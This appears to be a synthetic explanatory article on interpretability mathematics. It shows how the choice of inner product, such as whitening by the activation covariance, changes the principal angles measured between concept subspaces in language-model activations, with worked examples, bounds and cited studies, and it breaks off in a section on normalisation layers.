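# How the choice of inner product changes measured angles between concept subspaces

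## What does it mean to measure an angle between two concept subspaces?

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, often represent a concept, such as truthfulness or the month of the year, by a direction or a small subspace in a network's internal activations. They use the angle between two such subspaces to measure how related the concepts are. A small angle suggests that the concepts share machinery inside the network, and an angle near 90° suggests that they do not. Every angle depends on an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so determines how long vectors are and which ones are perpendicular. Interpretability papers usually use the familiar dot product, also called the Euclidean inner product, without comment.

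### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a vector for each token, called the activation or hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to this vector instead of replacing it. The vector after any layer is therefore the sum of the token's input embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all layers so far. This running total is called the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 coordinates.

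A single coordinate rarely corresponds to anything a person would name, so researchers look for meaning in combinations of coordinates. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin, and a concept subspace is one that researchers take to represent a concept. There is some evidence that models themselves use subspaces to represent features. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them.

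### How a concept becomes a direction or a subspace

The simplest method is to average the model's activations on texts where the concept is present, then subtract its average activations on texts where the concept is absent. This difference of means, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, is a single direction.

One direction may not be enough to represent a concept, because a concept can vary in several ways. A common extension is to collect many differences between activations and keep their principal components, the directions along which the differences vary most. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) builds one subspace per behaviour this way, centring the differences first so that the components reflect variation among the differences, not their average.

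Another approach is to train a linear probe, which is a weight vector $w$ that gives each activation $h$ a score $w^\top h$. Training chooses $w$ so that the score separates texts with the concept from texts without it.

The fourth recipe intervenes on the model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a matrix $R$ with $k$ orthonormal columns, meaning columns of length one at right angles to each other. The researcher takes the activation $h_o$ from one prompt and the activation $h_c$ from another, and swaps only the part that lies in the subspace:

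$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

If the model's answer changes as it should when only the concept changes, the subspace carries the concept. An optimiser adjusts $R$ to make the swap work as often as possible.

### Displacement directions and readout directions

These recipes yield vectors with different uses. A difference of means is a displacement from one activation to another, and a researcher can add it to an activation to push the model towards the concept, which is known as steering. A probe is a readout that is only meant to be multiplied with activations to give a score.

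Truthfulness illustrates the difference between displacement and readout directions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) took questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, followed each with an answer the benchmark marks as true or false, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The displacement direction for truthfulness is $\Delta\mu$, the mean activation over true answers minus the mean over false ones. They needed the covariance of the activations to compute the readout direction.

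The activation covariance $\Sigma$ is a matrix with one row and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates over a stated set of inputs, and its other entries measure how much pairs of coordinates vary together. For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top \Sigma u$ is the variance of the activations along $u$.

Sadeghi and Becker used the covariance within each class, $\Sigma_W$, which leaves out the gap between true and false answers and keeps only the spread among answers of the same kind. The classical formula for a good linear separator, Fisher's discriminant, is then

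$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

The inverse gives less weight to directions along which answers of the same kind vary a lot, because a difference along them is weak evidence about whether an answer is true.

Consider a made-up case with two coordinates, where true answers lie on average 3 units further along the first coordinate and 1 unit further along the second, so that $\Delta\mu = (3, 1)$. Suppose that within each class the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The readout direction is then $w = (0.03, 1)$. The two class means are a third of a standard deviation apart when scored along $\Delta\mu$ and just over one standard deviation apart when scored along $w$, so $w$ is a much better detector. But $\Delta\mu$ still correctly describes how activations differ, on average, between false and true answers. The Euclidean angle between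 the two vectors is about 70°, although either could reasonably be called the direction for truthfulness.

The two kinds of vector also transform differently when the units change. If we measure the first coordinate in units ten times as large, the displacement becomes $(0.3, 1)$. The readout's weight on that coordinate must grow tenfold to keep every score the same, so the readout also becomes $(0.3, 1)$. The angle between them is now 0°, although only the units have changed. This rescaling is the simplest case of whitening, which the next section covers.

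The difference between the two roles seems to matter for behaviour in real models. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions running from a discriminant of this kind to the plain mean difference. They tested each direction as both a probe and a steering vector for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They held steering's side effect on unrelated text fixed, so that no direction could score better merely by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was. Their directions come from a formula, so the result may not fully carry over to probes trained by gradient descent. It is still a good reason to check which kind of direction one has before measuring an angle with it.

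Principal components of differences are also displacements, since they are built from differences. DAS subspaces are harder to classify because the swap uses the same matrix for readout and displacement. It reads the activation's coordinates in the subspace with $R^\top$ and writes the new ones back with $R$.

### Principal angles

The angle between two lines lies between 0° and 90°, and its cosine is the absolute value of the dot product of unit vectors along the lines. Two planes in a space of thousands of dimensions have two such angles, called principal angles. In general, two subspaces have as many principal angles as the smaller one has dimensions.

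The definition is recursive. Given subspaces $A$ and $B$, search all unit vectors $u$ in $A$ and $v$ in $B$ for the pair with the largest dot product. The angle between them is the first principal angle, $\theta_1$. Set that pair $(u_1, v_1)$ aside, and search again among the vectors of $A$ perpendicular to $u_1$ and the vectors of $B$ perpendicular to $v_1$, which gives $\theta_2$. Continue until the smaller subspace runs out of dimensions. In symbols,

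$$\cos\theta_k = \max_{u \in A,\; v \in B} u^\top v, \qquad \|u\| = \|v\| = 1,\quad u \perp u_1,\dots,u_{k-1},\quad v \perp v_1,\dots,v_{k-1}.$$

The standard method for computing principal angles comes from *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973). It avoids a direct search and has two steps. The first finds an orthonormal basis for each subspace, usually by QR decomposition, and stores the two bases as the columns of matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The second computes the singular values of the small matrix $Q_A^\top Q_B$. In descending order, these are the cosines of the principal angles.

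This works because any unit vector in $A$ has the form $Q_A y$ for some unit vector $y$, and any unit vector in $B$ has the form $Q_B z$ for some unit vector $z$. Their dot product is $y^\top (Q_A^\top Q_B)\, z$, and its largest value over unit $y$ and $z$ is, by definition, the largest singular value of $Q_A^\top Q_B$. Adding the perpendicularity constraints gives the remaining singular values in order. Björck and Golub also warned against computing very small angles from cosines, because the cosine barely changes near 0°. They compute the sines of such angles instead, which are the singular values of $(I - Q_A Q_A^\top)\,Q_B$.

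*Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (Mandolesi, 2021) gives an example in four dimensions. The subspace $A$ has the basis $(1,0,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0,1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and $B$ is the plane of the first two coordinates. Then $Q_A^\top Q_B$ is the identity matrix divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so both singular values are about 0.71 and both principal angles are 45°.

A principal angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and the number of 0° angles equals the dimension of their intersection. If every angle is 0°, the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. An angle of 90° means that some direction in one subspace is perpendicular to all of the other, at least when the two have equal dimension. If every angle is 90°, each vector in $A$ is perpendicular to each vector in $B$. Subspaces often have a mix of angles. For example, a floor and a wall meet at a right angle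 in the everyday sense, but as planes in three dimensions they share a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

The full list of principal angles fixes the relative position of two subspaces up to a rotation of the whole space. Papers seldom print the full list, and any single number that replaces it loses information. For example, two planes with angles 0° and 90° share a direction and two planes with angles 60° and 60° share none, yet both pairs have an average cosine of 0.5. The average squared cosine, another popular summary, separates these two pairs (0.5 against 0.25) but gives the same value to other pairs that differ.

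### An example: months, weekdays and sums

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used principal angles to test whether Llama-3.1-8B handles different cyclic concepts with the same mechanism. They asked the model which month comes six months after August, for example, along with similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain addition problems. For each task, they ran DAS to find one subspace for the starting concept, one for the offset (the "six") and one for the answer. At layer 18, where the model appears to combine the two inputs, the best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and between 14 and 16 for hours and addition.

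For each pair of tasks, they then computed the singular values of $A^\top B$ for the matching subspaces and averaged them. An average of 0 means the subspaces are orthogonal, and 1 means they coincide or one contains the other. For the answer subspaces, the average rose around layers 16 to 20, far above the level for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces.

This kind of baseline is necessary because even unrelated subspaces overlap a little. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on unsafe content in image generators, puts the average squared cosine of two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space at $k/d$. For 16 dimensions out of 4,096, that is about 0.004. An average cosine cannot exceed the square root of the average squared cosine, so chance gives at most about 0.06 on the scale that Feucht and colleagues use. Random subspaces of this size are close to perpendicular,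 and an average well above 0.06 needs some explanation.

In addition to measuring angles, Feucht and colleagues tested the claim by copying the answer part of the activation from a prompt such as "6+8=" into a question about months. They then checked whether the model answered February, the month that corresponds to 14. Across the three cyclic tasks, the copied sum produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. They conclude that the model first adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month or a weekday.

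### The inner product in the measurement

The calculation above uses the Euclidean inner product. The columns of $A$ and $B$ are orthonormal under the dot product, and $A^\top B$ is a table of dot products. The swap in DAS also depends on this inner product, because it uses $RR^\top$ to replace what lies in the subspace and preserve what is perpendicular to it in the Euclidean sense. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses the same inner product to compare the weights of a model's attention heads, and *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses it to compare a fine-tuned model with its original. The two papers on behaviours and on image generators use it too. These examples are not a survey, but they are typical of how the field computes angles.

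The dot product treats a one-unit step the same in every direction. This would be a natural choice if activations varied about equally in every direction, but they do not. Activations are anisotropic when their variance or mean is concentrated in a few directions. An isotropic cloud of activations is a ball around the origin, while an anisotropic one may be long and thin or centered far from the origin.

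Activations in current models are highly anisotropic. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) collected residual streams from six open models and scaled each vector to length one. Thirty principal components accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance, in spaces of roughly 5,000 dimensions. If the variance were spread evenly, thirty directions would account for well under 1%. The study pooled all layers of each model, so part of the concentration may come from differences between layers.

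This also bears on the cyclic-concepts result, because Feucht and colleagues kept training stable by starting each DAS subspace inside the principal components that hold at least 90% of the variance for that task. Similar prompts are likely to have similar top components, so two subspaces may overlap somewhat even before training. Random subspaces from the full 4,096 dimensions would not have this source of overlap. The copying experiment makes it unlikely that the whole overlap arises this way, but the size of the average is harder to interpret than its distance from chance suggests.

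The dot product is one of many inner products. Any symmetric positive definite matrix $G$ defines an inner product $u^\top G v$, with its own lengths and right angles, and the dot product is the case where $G$ is the identity matrix $I$. Multiplying $G$ by a positive constant changes no angle, because the constant cancels out of the cosine. Weighting some directions more than others can change angles, as in the truthfulness example, where a new unit on one axis changed the angle from 70° to 0°. Feucht and colleagues reported one average cosine for each pair of tasks, with $G = I$, and another inner product could have given different values.

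## How far can a change of inner product move a principal angle?

If two subspaces share no direction, some inner product makes them orthogonal and another makes them nearly coincide. The only limit on how far a principal angle can move is how unequally the new inner product weights different directions. A short formula gives this limit for any degree of inequality.

### Angles under a general inner product

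Let $G$ be a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that $u^\top G u > 0$ for every nonzero vector $u$. The length of $u$ under $G$ is $\|u\|_G = \sqrt{u^\top G u}$, and the cosine between two vectors is

$$\cos_G(u, v) = \frac{u^\top G v}{\|u\|_G\,\|v\|_G}.$$

Principal angles under $G$ have the same recursive definition as before, but use the cosine under $G$ instead of the ordinary one. The unit vectors have length one under $G$, and each new pair must be perpendicular under $G$ to the earlier pairs.

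A small example will serve for the rest of this section. Take the lines through $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (3, -1)$, and suppose that activations have variance 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation, so that $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$. Three inner products give three very different angles:

| Inner product | $u^\top G v$ | $u^\top G u$ and $v^\top G v$ | Cosine | Angle |
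|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G = I$ | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 36.9° |
| $G = \Sigma^{-1}$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 90° |
| $G = \Sigma$ | 80 | 82 | 0.976 | 12.7° |

The two vectors agree on the first coordinate and disagree on the second. Weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the agreement until it exactly cancels the disagreement, making the vectors orthogonal, while weighting by $\Sigma$ increases the agreement. A later section covers researchers' reasons for using $\Sigma^{-1}$ for displacement directions and $\Sigma$ for readout directions.

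### Computing the angles

Any symmetric positive definite $G$ factors as $G = L^\top L$ with $L$ invertible. Then $u^\top G v = (Lu)^\top (Lv)$, so the angle between $u$ and $v$ under $G$ is the ordinary angle between $Lu$ and $Lv$. This turns the general problem into the Euclidean one:

1. Factor $G = L^\top L$, for example by Cholesky decomposition, which gives a triangular $L$.
2. Multiply the basis of each subspace by $L$.
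3. Apply the method of Björck and Golub to the new bases. The singular values are now the cosines of the principal angles under $G$.

For $G = \Sigma^{-1}$ in the example, $L = \mathrm{diag}(1/3, 1)$ sends $u$ to $(1, 1)$ and $v$ to $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. For $G = \Sigma$, $L = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ sends them to $(9, 1)$ and $(9, -1)$, which are 12.7° apart.

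The choice of factor does not affect the angles. If $L_1^\top L_1 = L_2^\top L_2 = G$, then $R = L_2 L_1^{-1}$ satisfies $R^\top R = L_1^{-\top} G L_1^{-1} = I$. The two factors therefore differ only by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves Euclidean angles. For example, a triangular factor and the symmetric square root $G^{1/2}$ produce different coordinates but the same angles.

There is also a formula with no factor in it at all. Risteski and Trenčevski (2001), in *Principal Values and Principal Subspaces of Two Subspaces of Vector Spaces*, prove that the squared cosines are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the two bases, and that neither a change of basis nor a rotation of the space affects them. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are the bases, replacing them by $LA$ and $LB$ in this result gives the matrix

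$$(A^\top G A)^{-1}\,(A^\top G B)\,(B^\top G B)^{-1}\,(B^\top G A),$$

in which only $G$ appears. With one vector on each side, it reduces to the square of the cosine above.

Knyazev and Argentati (2002), in *Principal Angles between Subspaces in an A-Based Scalar Product*, developed algorithms for general inner products (their $A$ is $G$ here). In a talk with the same title, Argentati and Knyazev explained that they wanted methods that need only matrix-vector products, because the full matrix may be unavailable or too large. They also noted that all the popular software of the time still computed only cosines, although Björck and Golub had warned that this is inaccurate for small angles. In single precision, a cosine cannot separate angles below about 0.02° from zero. This matters more under a general inner product, since a strong weighting can shrink a moderate angle to nearly zero. Their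 method combines sines and cosines, and Knyazev's free MATLAB function *subspacea* implements it for any symmetric positive definite matrix.

### Whitening

Suppose $L^\top L = \Sigma^{-1}$, and replace every activation $h$ by $Lh$. This change of coordinates is called whitening. The covariance of the new activations is $L \Sigma L^\top = I$, so they vary equally in every direction. Measuring the angle between two displacements with $G = \Sigma^{-1}$ is the same as whitening the activations and then measuring it with the dot product.

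Readout directions, as in the truthfulness example, transform differently from displacements. Since $w^\top h = (L^{-\top} w)^\top (L h)$, a readout $w$ becomes $L^{-\top} w$ in the new coordinates. The dot product of two such readouts is $w_1^\top L^{-1} L^{-\top} w_2 = w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$. A single whitening therefore gives both weighted angles in the table. After whitening, $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ are perpendicular if they are displacements and 12.7° apart if they are readouts.

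The same reasoning applies beyond whitening. Every inner product amounts to a choice of coordinates in which to take dot products, and every invertible change of coordinates $L$ defines an inner product through $G = L^\top L$. The Euclidean angle has no special status here, since it is the angle in whatever coordinates the activations came in.

### What no inner product can change

Because $L$ is invertible, a vector lies in both $A$ and $B$ exactly when its image lies in both $L(A)$ and $L(B)$. The dimension of the intersection, which equals the number of 0° principal angles, is therefore the same under every $G$. In particular, if $A$ lies inside $B$, every principal angle is 0° under every $G$.

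To see this in the example, add a third coordinate with variance 1, so that $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1, 1)$, and let $e = (0, 0, 1)$. Let $A$ be the plane spanned by $(3, 1, 0)$ and $e$, and $B$ the plane spanned by $(3, -1, 0)$ and $e$. The planes share the third axis. With $G = \Sigma$, the formula from the previous subsection uses $A^\top G A = B^\top G B = \mathrm{diag}(82, 1)$ and $A^\top G B = \mathrm{diag}(80, 1)$, so the cosines are $80/82$ and 1. The principal angles are

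- 0° and 36.9° for $G = I$,
- 0° and 90° for $G = \Sigma^{-1}$,
- 0° and 12.7° for $G = \Sigma$.

The shared axis gives an angle of 0° every time, and the other angle changes exactly as it did for the two lines. The average cosine, the summary Feucht and colleagues reported, is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99 respectively.

A change of inner product can move each nonzero principal angle to any value above 0° and up to 90°, independently of the others. Only the dimensions of the two subspaces and of their intersection constrain the angles. To see why, let $(A, B)$ and $(A', B')$ be two pairs of subspaces of the same space that match in these three dimensions. Extend a basis of $A \cap B$ to a basis of $A$ and separately to a basis of $B$, then complete the combined vectors to a basis of the whole space. Do the same for $A'$ and $B'$. The linear map $L$ that sends each vector of the first basis to its counterpart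 in the second is invertible, and it carries $A$ to $A'$ and $B$ to $B'$. Under $G = L^\top L$, the first pair therefore has the same principal angles that the second pair has under the dot product.

For two $k$-dimensional subspaces that share $r$ directions, with $r < k$, the average cosine can take any value from $r/k$ up to, but not including, 1, depending on the inner product. In the example, $r/k = 1/2$, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives this minimum value.

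This floor rarely helps in practice. Two 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space almost never share an exact direction unless someone has built them to, and noise in the estimates would separate any direction they did share. So $r$ is usually 0, and the floor is zero. Two directions 1° apart may look shared, but the algebra is the same as for any other pair of distinct directions.

### Making two subspaces orthogonal

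The general argument above proves that some inner product makes any two subspaces orthogonal if they meet only at zero. It is worth writing that inner product down, because the construction is so easy. Put a basis of $A$ and a basis of $B$ side by side as the columns of a matrix, and add further columns until the matrix $M$ is square and invertible. This is possible because the two bases together are linearly independent. Now set

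$$G = (M M^\top)^{-1}.$$

Then $M^\top G M = I$, so the columns of $M$ are orthonormal under $G$. Every basis vector of $A$ is therefore perpendicular to every basis vector of $B$, and the subspaces are orthogonal.

In two dimensions, with $u$ and $v$ as the columns of $M$, $M M^\top$ is $\mathrm{diag}(18, 2)$. Its inverse, $\mathrm{diag}(1/18, 1/2)$, is half of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and so gives the same angles. In this example, the inner product that comes from the spread of the activations happens to be the one that the construction would produce from $u$ and $v$ alone, up to a factor of 2.

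An inner product fitted to two subspaces can make them orthogonal whatever they represent, so orthogonality under some inner product is no evidence that two concepts are unrelated. The angle may still mean something if the researcher chose $G$ for reasons unrelated to the two subspaces.

### How unequal weights limit the change

The construction can require a very lopsided $G$. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $G$ to its smallest, known as its condition number. It equals 1 only when $G$ is a multiple of the identity. In the example $\kappa$ is 9 for both $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$. If $\theta$ is the Euclidean angle between two lines and $\theta_G$ is the angle under $G$, then

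$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\,\tan\frac{\theta}{2} \;\le\; \tan\frac{\theta_G}{2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa}\,\tan\frac{\theta}{2},$$

with $\theta_G$ capped at 90°, as for any angle between lines. This is a form of the generalised Wielandt inequality. Wielandt bounded the angle that two perpendicular lines can reach, and Bauer and Householder extended his result to any starting angle. The symmetric version with half-angles comes from Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, who state it for two arbitrary inner products on the same space.

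There is a short proof for lines. Take any nonzero $x$ on the first line and $y$ on the second, and compare the lengths of their difference and their sum:

$$\frac{\|x - y\|^2}{\|x + y\|^2} = \frac{\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x^\top y}{\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 + 2\,x^\top y}.$$

This ratio is smallest when $x$ and $y$ have equal length and $x^\top y \ge 0$, and it then equals $(1 - \cos\theta)/(1 + \cos\theta) = \tan^2(\theta/2)$. So $\tan(\theta/2)$ is the minimum of $\|x - y\| / \|x + y\|$ over all nonzero $x$ and $y$ on the two lines. The same holds under $G$ when lengths and the angle are both measured under $G$.

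Moving from the dot product to $G$ multiplies the length of each vector by a factor between $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ and $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the extreme eigenvalues of $G$. Each ratio therefore changes by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\kappa}$ in either direction, where $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$, and so does the minimum. Replacing $y$ by $-y$ inverts the ratio, so the minimum cannot exceed 1, which gives the cap.

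The worked example reaches both ends of the bound. The tangent of half of 36.9° is $1/3$, and $\sqrt{\kappa} = 3$. The upper end is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which gives the 90° angle under $\Sigma^{-1}$. The lower end is $(1/3)/3 = 1/9$, which gives the 12.7° angle under $\Sigma$.

Lin and Sinnamon also worked out exactly when equality holds. If the two vectors are scaled to length one, the angle grows as much as possible when their sum is an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ and their difference is an eigenvector for the largest. It shrinks as much as possible when the eigenvalues are swapped. The vectors $u$ and $v$ meet one of these conditions because their sum points along the first coordinate and their difference along the second, which are the directions that $\Sigma$ weights most and least.

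Rearranging the bound shows that the smallest $\kappa$ that can make two lines at angle $\theta$ perpendicular is $\cot^2(\theta/2)$. This is 9 for lines 36.9° apart, about 131 for lines 10° apart, and about 13,100 for lines 1° apart.

### From lines to every principal angle

The bound also applies to the smallest principal angle, because that is the smallest angle between any line in $A$ and any line in $B$. Lin and Sinnamon state this as a corollary, and *A Bauer-Hausdorff Matrix Inequality* gives Bauer and Householder's original result in a similar form, for vectors from two subspaces.

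The later angles need more care. The recursive definition requires each new pair to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and what counts as perpendicular changes with $G$. A change of inner product therefore changes the set over which the search runs, as well as the angles. The way round this is to describe each principal angle without mentioning perpendicularity:

$$\theta_k(A, B) = \min_{\substack{S \subseteq A \\ \dim S = k}}\;\max_{\substack{x \in S \\ x \neq 0}}\;\min_{\substack{y \in B \\ y \neq 0}}\;\theta(x, y),$$

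where $\theta(x, y)$ is the angle between the lines through $x$ and $y$. In words, choose a $k$-dimensional piece $S$ of $A$, find the vector in it that is furthest from $B$, and then choose $S$ so that this worst vector is as close to $B$ as possible. For the two planes in the example, the best one-dimensional choice is the shared axis, which gives 0°. The only two-dimensional choice is all of $A$, whose worst vector under the dot product is $u$, and this gives 36.9°.

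Knyazev, Jujunashvili and Argentati (2010) show in *Angles Between Infinite Dimensional Subspaces* that the squared cosines are the eigenvalues of the projection onto $B$ restricted to $A$. The minimax theorem for eigenvalues of symmetric matrices then gives the formula above. Their argument holds for any inner product.

In this formula only $\theta(x, y)$ depends on $G$, and the minima and the maximum are taken over the same sets for every inner product. The bound holds for each pair of lines, and its lower and upper limits both increase with $\theta$, so taking the minima and the maximum preserves it. Every principal angle $\theta_k$ therefore satisfies the same inequality as the angle between two lines, with the same $\kappa$.

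*Efficient localised model reduction for multiscale PDEs via Grassmannian interpolation* (2026) directly proves a slightly weaker version of the half-angle bound. It shows that an invertible linear map changes the sine of every principal angle by at most a factor of the map's condition number, which is $\sqrt{\kappa}$ for $L$. The half-angle bound implies this sine bound and is noticeably tighter for large angles. For subspaces that start at 90° with $\kappa = 100$, the sine bound allows the angle to fall to 5.7°, while the half-angle bound allows it to fall only to 11.4°.

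### How wide the range is

The table lists the values that a principal angle can take under $G$, for several Euclidean starting angles and three values of $\kappa$.

| Euclidean angle | $\kappa = 4$ | $\kappa = 100$ | $\kappa = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.5° to 2.0° | 0.1° to 10.0° | 0.01° to 82.2° |
| 10° | 5.0° to 19.8° | 1.0° to 82.4° | 0.1° to 90° |
| 30° | 15.3° to 56.4° | 3.1° to 90° | 0.3° to 90° |
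| 60° | 32.2° to 90° | 6.6° to 90° | 0.7° to 90° |
| 90° | 53.1° to 90° | 11.4° to 90° | 1.1° to 90° |

At $\kappa = 4$, a Euclidean angle still gives the angle under the other inner product to within a factor of about two. At $\kappa = 100$, any Euclidean angle above 11.4° might be a right angle under the other inner product, and at $\kappa = 10{,}000$ even a 10° angle might be.

Activation covariances probably belong towards the right of the table. In *Functional Subspace*, thirty principal components held between 40 and 90% of the variance. At 40%, the average variance along those thirty directions is about 110 times the average along the other 5,000 or so, and at 90% it is about 1,500 times. The largest variance divided by the smallest is at least as large as these ratios of averages, so $\kappa$ for $\Sigma$ or $\Sigma^{-1}$ is at least in the hundreds. The study pooled all the layers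 of each model, so $\kappa$ for a single layer could differ.

These ranges are worst cases, and the angle between a particular pair of subspaces may hardly change. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular under the dot product, $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$, although $\kappa = 9$ would allow the angle to fall as low as 36.9°. The proof for lines compares only $x - y$ and $x + y$, which both lie in the joint span of $A$ and $B$, so $\kappa$ can be the condition number of $G$ restricted to that span. This is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $Q^\top G Q$, where the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis of the joint span. For two 16-dimensional subspaces, this matrix is at most 32 by 32.

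The restriction can make a large difference. If a third coordinate had variance 10,000, $\kappa$ for the whole of $\Sigma$ would rise to 10,000, but the restricted $\kappa$ would still be 9 because $u$ and $v$ have no component along that coordinate. The restriction may also lower $\kappa$ for the month and weekday subspaces under $G = \Sigma$, since training started each of them inside the top principal components for its task, away from the directions with the least variance. Anyone who has the covariance can compute the weighted angles directly, so the bound is mainly useful for interpreting a published Euclidean angle when the covariance is unavailable and $\kappa$ is known only roughly.

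## Does a language model single out one inner product?

A different inner product can change an angle to almost any value, and a language model's predictions do not determine which inner product to use. Its normalisation layers do use the Euclidean inner product, which is enough to make Euclidean angles in the residual stream well defined. The evidence that these angles measure how related two concepts are is much weaker.

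### Predictions leave the inner product open

At the end of its computation, a language model holds one vector $\lambda(x)$ for the context $x$ and one vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. The vectors $\gamma(y)$ are the unembedding vectors. The softmax function turns their products into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}.$$

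Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the vectors enter this formula only through the products $\lambda^\top \gamma$. Take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) &= \lambda^\top A^{-1} A\,\gamma \\
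&= \lambda^\top \gamma .
\end{aligned}$$

The scores are unchanged, so the probabilities are too. The training loss depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it doesn't change either. Adding the same vector to every unembedding also preserves the probabilities and the loss, because it changes every token's score by the same amount.

The angles do change. Suppose the difference between the unembeddings of "queen" and "king" is $(3, 1)$, and the difference between those of a French word and its English translation is $(3, -1)$. As in the previous section, the whitening matrix $A = \mathrm{diag}(1/3, 1)$ maps these vectors to $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. A context vector $\lambda = (1, 2)$ becomes $(3, 2)$. The logit of "queen" still exceeds that of "king" by 5, and the logit of the French word still exceeds that of its English translation by 1.

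Two models can therefore make the same predictions even though different concepts are orthogonal in each. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect Euclidean operations on these vectors to be semantically meaningful. They add the principle that concepts which can vary independently should be orthogonal, which does not come from the training objective. This principle leads to the causal inner product, covered in its own section below.

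The reparameterisation preserves the product of a change in $\lambda$ with a difference of unembeddings. For the unembeddings of "queen" and "king", this product is the amount by which the change in $\lambda$ raises the score of "queen" relative to "king". The difference of unembeddings acts as a linear function on changes in $\lambda$, so computing the product requires no inner product.

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves the same result starting from the activations. Multiplying the final hidden state by an invertible matrix $G$ does not change the token probabilities if the unembedding matrix is multiplied by $G^{-1}$ to compensate. Whitening the final state is one such change, so a model with perfectly isotropic final activations could make the same predictions as one with highly anisotropic activations. The result is theoretical, with no experiments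 on trained models.

### Trained networks with rewritten coordinates

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured how much this freedom matters in two trained networks. He multiplied the activations in one hidden layer by an invertible matrix $D$ and the weights of the final classifier by $D^{-1}$, then compared the activations of different inputs before and after the change.

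The first network was a small multilayer perceptron trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its predictions all stayed the same, and no output score changed by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. The second was a convolutional network trained to 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its predictions also stayed the same, and the cosine changed by 0.05 on average.

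Cain also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each activation by cosine. The old and new lists had an overlap of about 0.72 in both networks, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but an overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours were shared, so about 16% of each list was new.

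Cain also tested the effect of varying how unevenly $D$ stretches space on the CIFAR-10 network. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, the mean change in cosine was 0.08, and the nearest neighbour changed for 37% of activations. This ratio gives the inner product $D^\top D$ a $\kappa$ of 400. By the bound in the previous section, an inner product with this $\kappa$ could make any given pair of vectors more than 5.7° apart perpendicular. The average change was far smaller than this worst case.

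These are small networks, not language models, and they have no normalisation layers. Cain acknowledges that such layers may restrict the freedom. He also compared whole activations rather than concept subspaces. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra and give a rough idea of typical changes, but they do not show how far concept angles move in a transformer.

Cain relates his result to earlier work by Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) on matrix factorisation models, which predict a table of numbers from dot products of learned vectors. In some of these models, the dimensions of the vectors can be rescaled without changing the predictions, so the cosines between the learned vectors can be arbitrary.

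### Normalisation layers use Euclidean length

The reparameterisation of Park and colleagues acts at the end of the model. There is less freedom to reparameterise the residual stream, because a transformer normalises the activation before passing it to each layer. Many recent open models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square, equal to its Euclidean length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

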